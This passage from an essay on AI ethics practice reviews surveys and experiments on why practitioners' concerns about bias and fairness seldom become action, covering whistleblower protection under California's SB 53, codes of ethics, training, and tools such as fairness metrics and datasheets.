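Most people would first report a concern inside their own organisation. At DataKind UK, 84% would go to a manager or mentor and 82% to their team, while few would approach a union, a journalist or anyone else outside. About half (52%) knew of a whistleblowing policy at work, 24% said there was none, and the rest weren't sure.

California has gone further for a small group of employees. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the most advanced AI models. It bars them from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the authorities or to someone senior in the company. The largest developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal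 channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections would not have helped most of the people in this section. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A data scientist who finds that the bank's loan model treats women unfairly would be reporting a harm far below that threshold, and so would the engineer with the insurance map. The new protection is also for reporting a danger, not for refusing to work on it.

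Even for the employees it covers, the effect of a ban on retaliation depends on why they keep quiet. It should help if they fear for their jobs, and some engineers have reason to. After one of Widder's interviewees raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

But only 8% of DataKind UK's respondents thought that raising a concern with their manager would harm their job security, while 44% expected no personal consequences and 12% expected to benefit. Olson's respondents often doubted that speaking up would change the product. Protection against dismissal does little for someone who stays silent because they expect nobody to act. The monthly updates may matter more to them than the ban, since the company has to say what it is doing about the report.

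None of these surveys focused on the staff of frontier AI companies, and only one of Widder's 21 interviewees was working for a very large technology company at the time. Frontier AI staff could have quite different expectations, because they may find new jobs more easily but may also have more money to lose by leaving.

The number of reports alone would not show whether SB 53 works. From 2027, California's attorney general has to publish anonymised summaries of the reports the office receives. If reports rose from 5 in one year to 15 in the next, employees might have become more willing to speak, or the companies might have become more dangerous. Zero reports could mean that there are no problems to report or that employees are afraid to speak.

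Researchers would also need to know how many people had something to report. An outside body could survey the covered employees anonymously and ask whether they had seen a serious danger in the past year, whom they told, what happened to them and whether the company changed anything. It should ask the same questions of colleagues in the same companies whose jobs the law doesn't cover, since both groups would see the same news and work under the same executives. If the share who reported a danger rose among covered employees and stayed flat among the others, SB 53 would be the most likely cause. The comparison would be weaker if people didn't know which group they were in, so the survey should first ask whether they think the law protects them.

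Researchers can now measure a baseline in California only by asking people to remember 2025, but they could still measure one directly in places that have not yet passed such a law.

A company could also run an experiment: send a reminder of the law and the anonymous channel to a randomly chosen half of its eligible staff, wait three months, send it to the rest, and compare the number of reports from each half. But with 200 eligible employees and a handful of reports a year, the two halves would probably differ by one or two reports whether or not the reminder had an effect, so several companies would have to pool their results.

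## Why does concern so often fail to become practice?

Practitioners who worry about bias or data misuse may do little about it because they don't know how, because their employers put other work first, or because somebody else makes the decision. Researchers have found evidence for all three explanations. A few researchers reject the question, arguing that practitioners make ethical judgements every day without calling them ethical, or that principles only take shape during the work, so nobody has a finished set to apply.

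Several explanations can apply to the same person. The data scientist at the bank may be unsure which fairness metric suits a loan model, have no time to find out, and report to a manager who would release the model anyway. A course on fairness metrics would solve only the first of these problems.

### Lack of knowledge

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers from 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. They took 15 possible obstacles to ethical AI from an earlier review of research and asked respondents how far they agreed with each. Respondents agreed most often that a lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle (81.8%). Smaller majorities agreed about the absence of legal frameworks (69.7%) and the absence of bodies to monitor AI (68.7%).

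People tend to agree with items on a ready-made list, and on average about 66% of respondents agreed with each obstacle. Respondents also didn't have to say whose knowledge was lacking, so an engineer could agree while thinking of managers' knowledge. The figure for practitioners alone is uncertain. Khan and colleagues list 29 lawmakers and 52 practitioners, which leaves 18 people unaccounted for. All 52 practitioners agreed that lack of ethical knowledge was an obstacle. If the missing 18 were practitioners who didn't agree, the true share was 74%.

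*Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) asked 100 practitioners how familiar they were with AI ethics. Of these, 13% called themselves very familiar, 41% reasonably familiar and 33% somewhat familiar, while 13% said they knew little or nothing about it. Because 71% had worked on AI for two years or less, more senior people may know more. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of 414 people from 43 countries, found that familiarity with ethical principles varied by role and region.

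Practitioners surveyed by Pant and colleagues were far more aware of ethical principles than the published percentages suggest. The paper reports that 18.03% were aware of privacy and 12.11% of fairness, but these are shares of all the boxes ticked, not of the people surveyed. The percentages fit a total of 355 ticks, which means that 64 of the 100 people ticked privacy, 43 ticked fairness, and another 12 ticked "all".

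Knowledge also looks less important when people describe the obstacles in their own words. Pant and colleagues asked an open question about the main barriers, and 41% of participants wrote about human bias, which is more a cause of unfair systems than a reason for not testing them. Nineteen people said they found it hard to turn principles into working software, 13 mentioned cost, 13 said they lacked time to apply the principles, and 10 mentioned a poor understanding of AI. The contrast with the 81.8% resembles the difference between ticked and written worries about bias, though here the two surveys also reached different people.

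### What a practitioner would need to know

Someone can know fairness as a principle and still not know how to test a loan model for it. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in group A and 25 in group B would repay. A model that approves exactly these people satisfies equality of opportunity, because in both groups everyone who would repay gets a loan (a true positive rate of 100%). But it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

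A data scientist who sees only the failed metric might force the approval rates to match. She could do this in at least two ways, assuming that each model approves creditworthy people first:

| Model | Approved, A | Approved, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly the creditworthy | 50 | 25 | 100% | 100% | None |
| Approves 50 from each group | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 25 people in B get loans they won't repay |
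| Approves 25 from each group | 25 | 25 | 50% | 100% | 25 people in A who would repay get no loan |

The model that approves 50 applicants from each group passes both metrics, but half of its borrowers in group B will default. Anyone who treats passing a metric as proof of fairness would prefer this model to the one that makes no mistakes.

Real models make mistakes in both groups, which can make the metrics conflict even more. Suppose the bank's model approves 40 of the 50 creditworthy applicants in group A and 10 of the 50 who would not repay. In group B, it approves 20 of the 25 creditworthy applicants and 5 of the 75 who would not repay. In both groups, the true positive rate is 80% and 80% of approved borrowers repay. But applicants who would not repay have a 20% chance of getting a loan in group A and about a 7% chance in group B.

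Adjusting the model can't make all three numbers match. If p is the share of a group that is creditworthy, t the true positive rate, and v the share of approved borrowers who repay, then the chance that someone who won't repay gets a loan is:

t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

Even when t and v are the same in both groups, the result depends on p, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The three measures can agree only if the groups are equally creditworthy, or in special cases such as a model that never approves anyone who would default.

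*Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice* (Barocas and boyd, 2017) describes the same conflict in the dispute over software that courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the software had a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants. The company that made the software replied that its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Barocas and boyd point out that more sensitivity to bias might not have shown the company what to do, because choosing between the measures is a judgement about values.

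Practitioners need an agreed definition of fairness as well as training in statistics. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams have to agree with the people concerned on both the definition and a matching metric. A data scientist at a bank could explain what each metric would mean for borrowers, but she shouldn't have to choose between them alone.

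Many practitioners lack the statistical knowledge to compare fairness metrics. Deng and colleagues cite interviews from 2021 to 2025 with people who wanted to use fairness software but didn't understand how its metrics differed. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every metric without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. The model that approves 25 people from each group would look fair if its developers reported only approval rates.

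### Why deleting the sex column doesn't remove bias

In another study that Deng and colleagues describe, participants tried to reduce bias by deleting sex from the data before training a model. Deleting that column prevents the model from using it directly, but the model can still use other columns that carry much of the same information.

Suppose 60% of the women and 20% of the men who apply to the bank work part-time, and loan officers used to turn part-time workers down. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject part-time workers without knowing anyone's sex. It will then reject 60% of women and 20% of men. Job titles and career breaks can also stand in for sex.

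Deleting the gender column can also make a model less accurate. If a two-year career break usually means parental leave for a woman and unemployment for a man, it may predict repayment differently for each. A model without gender data has to treat both breaks alike, which is an example of aggregation bias.

If the bank deletes the gender column everywhere, nobody can compare how the model treats men and women. One data scientist told Barocas and boyd that he had to choose between knowing people's gender, so he could check the model for bias, and not knowing it, so he could claim that gender played no part in the model. The bank could keep the column out of the model and give it only to the people who test the results. This would let them find any bias, though it wouldn't remove it. But rules on collecting and using demographic data in finance may limit even this.

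Lack of knowledge explains mistakes like these well, but it is a weaker explanation for why experts leave checks undone. Deng and colleagues report that some fairness specialists said they had time for only superficial tests and would have done deeper ones with more time.

### Lack of priority

More than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI work loses out to other AI development. Managers resist responsible AI work when it costs money or delays a launch, and they assign software engineers to the product first. Teams that work on responsible AI are often severely understaffed.

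However, more than 120 of the studies also report a lack of knowledge. Since there are 161 studies, at least 80 must report both problems, so we can't tell from the counts which is the bigger obstacle. Many of the people studied also work on responsible AI as their job, and specialists in almost any field would probably tell an interviewer that their employer neglects their specialty.

The effects of changed incentives are more convincing evidence. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining models won support once customers asked for it, and others in which practitioners obtained resources by pointing to present or future regulation. A customer's request doesn't add to practitioners' technical knowledge, so if the work starts soon after the request, lack of knowledge can't have been the only obstacle.

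*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows how incentives affect individual employees. In late 2019 the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered outside their official jobs. Some volunteers couldn't work out how to fit it into their performance reviews. Employers most often judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and product teams tracked numbers such as clicks and new users.

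When work is judged by measurable results, a bias check is at a disadvantage even if everybody approves of it. Suppose a data scientist at a bank can spend two weeks either comparing errors across groups or reducing defaults by 1%. Her manager can report the fall in defaults. A successful bias check may prevent a complaint, but no one can count complaints that were never made.

Some of Rakova's interviewees therefore presented the work as protection against scandal, asking in meetings questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" At several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. These volunteers sometimes risked their careers, and some interviewees left their organisations within the following year. Since Rakova and colleagues recruited through contacts and referrals, and 21 of the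 26 people were in the United States, the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio et al. (2021) interviewed people from ten product teams, then led seven of the teams through planning a bias check in two 90-minute workshops. The teams had to choose a metric, decide which groups to compare and work out where to get the data. The researchers guided them through each step, which should have made up for some of the knowledge they lacked, but the teams still had difficulty.

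One team made software that detects fraud for money-transfer companies. Its fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side didn't want to mark almost every client as a fraudster. A member of the team said they "gave in to the commercial point of view". The team's manager said "the customer defines what is the best metric", meaning the money-transfer companies. The people whose payments the software might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. In the workshop, the team couldn't choose a fairness metric without consulting its clients.

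Another manager described pressure to release a product in many languages and regions at once, because "the gas pedal is to the metal". This left little time to consult people who knew what harm the product might do in each place. The nine practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) also described organisations that put speed ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some practitioners still have the same complaint.

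Commercial pressure doesn't explain every failure. In the workshops, one team's software identified skills in résumés, but the company's privacy rules left the team with no approved way to collect the demographic data needed for a bias check. Most people in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues put privacy ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, so a team that skips the check for privacy reasons may be following its ethical priorities.

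The survey by Khan and colleagues also gives some evidence against this explanation. Business interest came last of the 15 obstacles among both practitioners and lawmakers, although more than half of each group agreed that it was one. This evidence is weak, because a practitioner with an impossible deadline might not have thought of "business interest" as the cause.

### Lack of power

A practitioner who does nothing may not care, or may care and be unable to change the decision. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) couldn't separate these cases in their interviews with six people at five companies. Everyone said that taking ethics into account was useful but that their AI development practices didn't do it. All five companies had concerns about how well developers could understand their systems, but only three had taken clear action.

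Vakkuri and colleagues interpret concern without action as a lack of commitment, like that of someone who wants to lose weight but changes neither diet nor exercise. The comparison works only if developers control their work as much as dieters usually control what they eat. But a developer may need a manager's approval to spend a week making a model easier to inspect.

Survey questions about the importance of fairness can't separate indifference from powerlessness. Nor can questions about whether an organisation checks for bias. Researchers who ask about a respondent's last model should therefore add questions such as these:

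- Did you think it needed a bias check?
- Did you know how to run one, and did you have the data and the time?
- Who could decide whether to run it, and who could delay the release?
- Did you propose it, and what happened?
- If you said nothing, what did you expect would happen if you spoke up?

Someone who doesn't care would say no to the question about need, while someone without power would say yes and then name a person who refused or seemed certain to refuse. The question about expectations is there because people who think an objection is hopeless may never make one, and a researcher could easily mistake their silence for indifference.

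A few studies have addressed parts of this question. Olson and colleagues asked how often people could intervene, and Rakova and colleagues asked interviewees whether they had the autonomy to make decisions that mattered. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible AI work told Rakova and colleagues, "More senior people are making the decisions." This person had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the responsible AI team to talk to each other.

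Khan and colleagues also asked how badly seven of the obstacles would affect particular principles. One was "extra constraints", which covers office politics, interference by management and missing information. For both fairness and accountability, 82% called its effect major or catastrophic. About 60% said the same about the effect of lack of ethical knowledge on accountability. So the most widely recognised obstacle was not the one respondents considered most damaging, at least for accountability. But "extra constraints" is a broad label, and some respondents may have been thinking of missing information, which is a problem of knowledge.

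Lack of power can't be the whole explanation either. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, 42% of the practitioners whose teams had some control over their data did not say they considered fairness when collecting it, perhaps because they lacked time or knowledge. Deng and colleagues also cite studies in which middle and senior managers who worked on responsible AI spent their hiring budgets on product development instead. These managers had some power, but they may have had targets of their own to meet.

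### Are the surveys asking the wrong question?

Barocas and boyd, whose essay draws on interviews with data scientists, argue that critics miss much of the ethical thinking in everyday work. A data scientist who cleans loan records has to ask who is missing from them. When she tests the model, she has to decide how many wrong refusals are tolerable, and whether to give up some accuracy for a model she can explain to an applicant. Many data scientists consider these decisions part of being good at the job, but when asked about ethics directly, many say "this is not my area".

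Surveys that use the word "ethics" may make practitioners look more careless than they are. In interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues, all six people said their development practices did not take ethics into account, yet they described worries about whether their systems were predictable and who was responsible for them. One said he avoided the word because everyone understands it differently and can decide that it isn't relevant to them. Another, who worked on medical software, said that strict regulation made his company think about ethics even less, since the rules had already settled most of the questions.

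But the argument doesn't explain low figures from questions that never mention ethics. In Anaconda's 2022 poll, 19% of respondents ticked statistical fairness tests, a description practitioners should recognise whatever they call the work themselves. The careful work Barocas and boyd describe can also miss bias. A data scientist may worry for days about a model's overall error rate and never compare the rate for men with the rate for women. Barocas and boyd themselves say that the informal networks data scientists rely on for advice are insufficient. They don't report how many people they interviewed, so readers can't tell from their essay how common this hidden deliberation is.

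In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that most research on responsible AI treats principles as fixed commitments that a company applies well or badly. They think people work out what a principle requires when they encounter particular data, users and problems. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the point where a principle failed to reach practice, because the principle had no settled meaning before the work began.

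Two researchers from the University of Bath chose a field where nearly everyone has a strong moral purpose, to test explanations based on profit or indifference. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. The interviewees came from the police, private companies, research, and organisations that support survivors.

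In anti-trafficking work, a decision that looks technical can determine who gets hurt. A developer might train software to look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator and someone who supports survivors both want to stop exploitation, but the investigator may see a useful lead where the other sees a risk of exposing people to police surveillance. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people's professions and institutions affect which problems they notice, how much weight they give them, what they can do, and which concerns end up in the finished system.

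This explains well why committed people build different things. It also shows that lack of knowledge can mean more than not having taken a course, since an engineer may not know what a survivor would see at once. But it fits some cases poorly. If the bank's data scientist has chosen a metric, written the test and asked for two days to run it, she knows what the principle requires. If her manager says no, there is a real gap between her belief and her practice.

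The argument also makes it harder to say when an organisation has fallen short, because a company could defend almost any decision by saying that its understanding of fairness had developed during the project. 14 interviews in one unusual field can't show how much of the gap elsewhere comes from differences between professions. Researchers could test this part of the argument by giving the same system design to engineers, police officers and support workers, and comparing the problems each group finds.

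### Which remedy would each explanation predict?

If practitioners skip bias checks mainly because they lack knowledge, they should run more of them after learning what the metrics mean or getting software that explains them, even if their deadlines stay the same. If they skip the checks because other work takes priority, training should change little, and checks should become more common when employers schedule them and count them in performance reviews, or when customers and regulators demand them.

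If practitioners lack power, they need the authority to stop or delay a system. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference where several groups recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, including over whether a system should exist at all. They also recommended whistleblower protections for individual employees and a say for oversight committees and board members.

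If Barocas and boyd are right, survey figures for ethical practice will rise when researchers ask about specific tasks instead of ethics. They want data scientists to be more open about the small choices behind their models, so that critics can discuss those choices with them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument supports involving the people a system may harm while developers are still deciding what data to use. A principle written by a company's own staff would not be enough, because it would reflect only what they already notice.

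A remedy can be right and still appear to fail if another obstacle remains. Suppose a team runs a bias check only when it has the knowledge, time and permission to do so. Half of all teams have the knowledge, half have permission, and one in ten has the time. If these conditions are independent, 2.5% of teams run the check. Training every team would raise this to 5%, while giving every team time would raise it to 25%. In real companies the conditions probably occur together, since an employer that cares about bias is likely to provide all three. But the example shows why a company should find out what its teams lack before it pays for training.

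## Do courses, codes and tools change what practitioners do?

Researchers have run few experiments on what gets practitioners to act on ethical concerns. In one, reading a code of ethics made no detectable difference to what software developers said they would do. In another, engineers built less biased models when they had better data, while a reminder about bias did little to reduce it. In a third, engineers noticed ethical problems sooner when a dataset came with a written description. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among the 161 studies they reviewed.

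### How many students learn about AI ethics?

In Anaconda's 2020 poll, 18% of students said they were learning about AI ethics and 15% of instructors said they were teaching it, according to The Next Web's *Study* (2020). The 15% is almost certainly a share of instructors, because Anaconda surveyed individuals, but the company wrote that "only 15% of universities" offered training in data science ethics.

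The share of instructors who teach ethics could be very different from the share of universities that offer it. If every university had 20 data science instructors and three of them taught ethics, only 15% of instructors would teach the subject, but every university would offer it. The 18% figure for students is also a poor guide to how many graduate without any ethics teaching, because a first-year student who will take the course in her final year would say she isn't learning it.

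In 2018, the US National Academies recommended that data science degrees include ethics throughout. *Integrating data science ethics into an undergraduate major* (Baumer, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes how Smith College, a liberal arts college, has tried to do this in its statistics and data science major. Ethics comes up in every course and takes up about a quarter of the final-year course. In one exercise, students read ethical guidelines and work out which principles are missing. The department also considers how well job candidates engage with data science ethics.

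Most of Smith College's ethics lessons each fit into a single class, so other universities could copy them. But Baumer and colleagues say that many universities lack Smith's resources and that few teachers are trained in algorithmic bias. ABET, which accredits degrees, left ethics out of the first draft of its criteria for data science and added it in the second.

Universities often evaluate ethics courses by asking students or instructors about them, without testing what students learned. Even a good test at the end of term would not show whether graduates run more bias checks three years later.

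### Can training help people turn principles into designs?

A 2026 survey by Evans and Maris found that professionals' confidence varied by task and that they had particular difficulty turning ethics requirements into design measures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) reports the result without percentages, so the size of the problem is unclear. Respondents wanted practical exercises, realistic cases and concrete tools. The survey came from a European project that also develops training, so its organisers have some interest in finding a need for it. Still, the result fits the study by Pant and colleagues, where difficulty applying principles came up more often than a poor understanding of AI.

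Prégent and Grinbaum designed a three-hour session for the same project. After a short lecture, small groups spend 90 minutes on a fictional case. They use a checklist to look for ethical issues, match them to general requirements such as privacy or human oversight, and choose up to eight measures from a long list. Then they discuss where the measures conflict. For instance, keeping detailed logs makes a company more accountable but can put users' privacy at risk.

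In one case, a self-driving taxi collects an elderly patient from a hospital and blocks an ambulance that has its lights on but its siren off. A remote operator takes two minutes to move the taxi. Engineers could easily spend the whole session on how the taxi should recognise a silent ambulance and never ask why the operator took so long. Prégent and Grinbaum saw technical experts in their sessions sometimes fix on one technical problem and overlook other concerns. People training as reviewers tended instead to pick dozens of measures without considering whether anyone had the time or money for them.

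The pilot sessions reached 432 people in 2026, but only one session, with 15 participants, was for working AI researchers and engineers. Prégent and Grinbaum relied on informal observation and did not measure what anyone learned. The pilots helped them improve the exercises but can't show that participants now design systems differently.

### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) uses 11 short scenarios to test whether the code affects such decisions. Some came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online and others from an earlier study of business students. Each scenario offered two courses of action and an "unsure" option.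 The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

All participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals.

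Two scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could write software that evades a test, as in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In the other, the developer could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at work.

| | Saw the code | Did not see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals who would write it | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
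| Students who would take the data home | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals who would take it home | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

(McNamara and colleagues label the answers to the Volkswagen scenario only A and B in their results. But 19 students recognised the scandal and none of them would write the software, so at most 44 students could have chosen to write it. Since 47 chose B, the answer in favour of writing it must be A.)

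Of the 105 professionals, 40% said they would write software to evade a test, but 100 said ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. At least 37 people must have given both answers. Few surveys show both what people value and what those same people say they would do.

The experiment is good evidence that the code had no large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 19 percentage points in a scenario that divides people evenly. Testing 11 scenarios also required a stricter threshold for statistical significance. The experiment would probably have missed an effect that changed one decision in ten.

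The comparison group was also told that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to that message. This may be less than the code would add in a company that never mentions ethics. McNamara and colleagues tracked how the students, but not the professionals, used the web page with the full code. Excluding two students who had barely looked at it did not change the results.

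In a press release from NC State (2018), Murphy-Hill said that keeping the code of ethics up to date was admirable, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour. One possibility is to teach people about past scandals. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn the story, so students who follow such news may already have been more careful, or they may have seen which answer would look good.

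### Why an enforced code could still work

Participants in this experiment lost nothing by ignoring the code, and nobody would have backed them up for following it. An enforced code changes both. Suppose the bank's code says that no loan model can be used until someone outside the team has compared its errors across groups, and the bank disciplines managers who skip this step. When the data scientist asks for two days for the comparison, her manager now has more to lose by refusing than by agreeing.

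This rule could work even if reading it changed nobody's opinion. The data scientist wouldn't need to remember its wording or find it persuasive, as long as her manager expected the bank to enforce it. McNamara and colleagues didn't test the effect of expected enforcement, so their null result is no evidence for or against enforced codes. Such a code could still fail, because a manager under pressure could order a superficial check to satisfy it.

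Enforcement also requires somebody to notice when people break the rules. Checkpoint eLearning describes interviews that the Institute of Business Ethics and the company Acteon held with senior leaders about how organisations help staff use generative AI responsibly. The interviews suggested that an organisation can be unaware of a gap between its AI principles and its employees' behaviour. They concerned people who use AI, but the same could happen with those who build it. The bank would notice a missing report more easily than a breach of a rule that simply tells staff to be fair.

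### Why good answers to scenarios don't show good conduct

Codes have had better results in other fields. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. But these studies also used simulated decisions, and people may behave differently at work.

A scenario identifies the dilemma for respondents and lists their options. At work, a data scientist first has to notice that the loan records leave out rejected applicants, and then think of a remedy. Respondents can also refuse on a questionnaire without consequences, whereas the engineer who objected to the rounded insurance map ended up leaving his job. And someone who has just read that a company values its code of ethics can guess which answer the researchers hope to see.

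Scenarios can also make people look less ethical than they are. A developer who ticks "unsure" because neither option seems right might find a third option at work, such as asking a lawyer. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, as research on ethical behaviour often does. They used a questionnaire partly because people in their early interviews couldn't remember ethical decisions from their own work or seemed uncomfortable discussing them.

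### What engineers built with better data, reminders and guidance

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided these problems in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) by examining software that engineers had built. About 400 people each wrote an algorithm to predict a person's maths score from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. Most were students on a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Of the students, 31% had already worked as software engineers at well-known companies.

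The researchers gave participants data from an international test of adult skills, and had them predict the scores of 20,000 other people whose real scores were known to the researchers alone. They divided the participants at random into four groups:

- One group received data that represented the population well.
- A comparison group received data with a skewed selection of people.
- Another group received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
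- The last group received the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

The experimental plan in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes the skewed data as a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased it against women. The researchers also varied the pass mark and the extra credit for students within each group to see how much rewards mattered. To test directly for discrimination, they gave the algorithms pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

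Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with representative data built less biased algorithms, and about a third of the benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. A company that gives its data scientists poor data may therefore also get less effort from them and mistake the result for indifference.

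The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by making their errors less variable. It did little to stop them from erring in the same direction. Accuracy can improve in this way because, for any set of predictions:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose an algorithm underestimates women's scores by 10 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average squared error for women is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder prompts the engineer to work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 15, the average squared error falls to 10² + 15² = 325, but the algorithm still underestimates women by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

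The technical paper had mixed results. Engineers who understood it succeeded in reducing bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. One common way to correct a skewed sample is to give each person a weight:

weight = 1 / (probability that someone like this appears in the data)

If the data includes half of all high-scoring men but only a tenth of high-scoring women, the weights are 2 and 10, so each of these women counts five times as much as each of these men. The engineer has to estimate the probabilities, and bad estimates can make the predictions worse.

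This result doesn't prove that teaching everyone the method would remove the bias. The researchers randomized only who received the paper, so the people who understood it may have been better engineers to begin with. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their registered plan that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the advice.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. Yet women in the UCL and Pew surveys worried more about bias than men did. The surveys and the experiment had different participants, and the experiment could have missed a small difference because only 29% of its engineers were women. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a team more concerned about fairness will build fairer models.

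Mixed teams had a different advantage. Two men's errors tended to be more alike, so averaging their predictions cancelled fewer mistakes than averaging a man's and a woman's. If two algorithms are equally accurate, with error variance σ² and correlation r between their errors, the variance of the averaged error is:

σ² × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging reduces the variance by 10% if the correlation is 0.8 and by 30% if it is 0.4. These correlations are hypothetical, and averaging would not remove a bias that both algorithms share.

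The experiment differed most from ordinary work in how the researchers rewarded people. Grades and bonuses depended on accuracy for a representative population, so engineers could earn more by correcting the skew. The bank would probably test its loan model on past borrowers, the same skewed group it used for training. A data scientist who corrected for the missing applicants might then get a worse test score and have to explain it to her manager. Cowgill and colleagues measured what engineers achieve when making a model fairer also earns them a reward, so it remains unclear what engineers do when fairness and rewards conflict.

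### Does a description of the data help?

An engineer has to notice that a dataset is skewed before correcting it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed a standard document to accompany each dataset, because the field had no agreed way to record where data came from and what its limits were. A datasheet for the bank's loan records would record that they contain repayment histories only for applicants the bank accepted.

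Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets by giving machine learning engineers a problem to solve with an unfamiliar set of face images and asking them to think aloud as they worked. Some had a datasheet describing the dataset's purpose, contents and possible uses, and how it was collected and labelled. These engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one.

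Boyd distinguishes between noticing a problem, understanding it, and deciding what to do about it. At the bank, a data scientist might notice that few older applicants appear in the records, find out that a branch serving many retired people had never sent its files, and then decide whether to delay the model. Engineers in the study relied heavily on the datasheet to understand the details of a problem they had noticed.

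The study also gave people the datasheet and time to read it, with a researcher listening. Both groups had to think aloud, which may have made everyone more attentive than usual but can't easily explain the difference between the groups. At work, the datasheet may be out of date or may not exist. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to keep documentation current when models changed quickly, and that it was often unclear who was responsible for it.

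### How people misread the tools

In many early studies, practitioners tried responsible AI tools only because researchers had provided them. Deng and colleagues report that companies have since adopted more of these tools, but that practitioners may misinterpret or distrust analyses meant to explain how a model works. They may then rely on a faulty model or ignore a real warning.

Even a correct chart can mislead. Suppose the bank's model uses ten columns that all carry nearly the same information about part-time work, such as weekly hours, contract type and holiday allowance. A tool that divides the credit for the model's predictions among the columns might give each one 6%. A data scientist who reads the chart one bar at a time would think that none of these columns matters much. Together they account for 60% of the credit, so the model could be relying mainly on a stand-in for sex.

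Software that calculates fairness metrics creates another opportunity for error. It can produce a dozen numbers in seconds, so practitioners can easily report only the flattering ones, as some did. Requiring them to name the metric before they saw any results might have prevented this, though better charts would not have.

Checklists have a similar weakness. Prégent and Grinbaum discuss the criticism that people may tick every box and assume they have met the requirement. Their own checklist includes the question "Does the dataset represent all relevant groups fairly", and a team could honestly answer yes without counting the people in each group. Prégent and Grinbaum respond that groups should use the list to start a discussion and should add their own questions. This seems sensible for a training session with a facilitator, but a team close to a release deadline has less reason to prolong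 the discussion.

### Would changing the job work better than training?

Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study behind the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, thinks companies have to change the conditions in which engineers build AI. "Training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference", she said. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues partly supports her, since engineers reduced bias more reliably with better data than with written advice. But some of those engineers understood and used the advice, so her statement is too strong if it means that training never helps.

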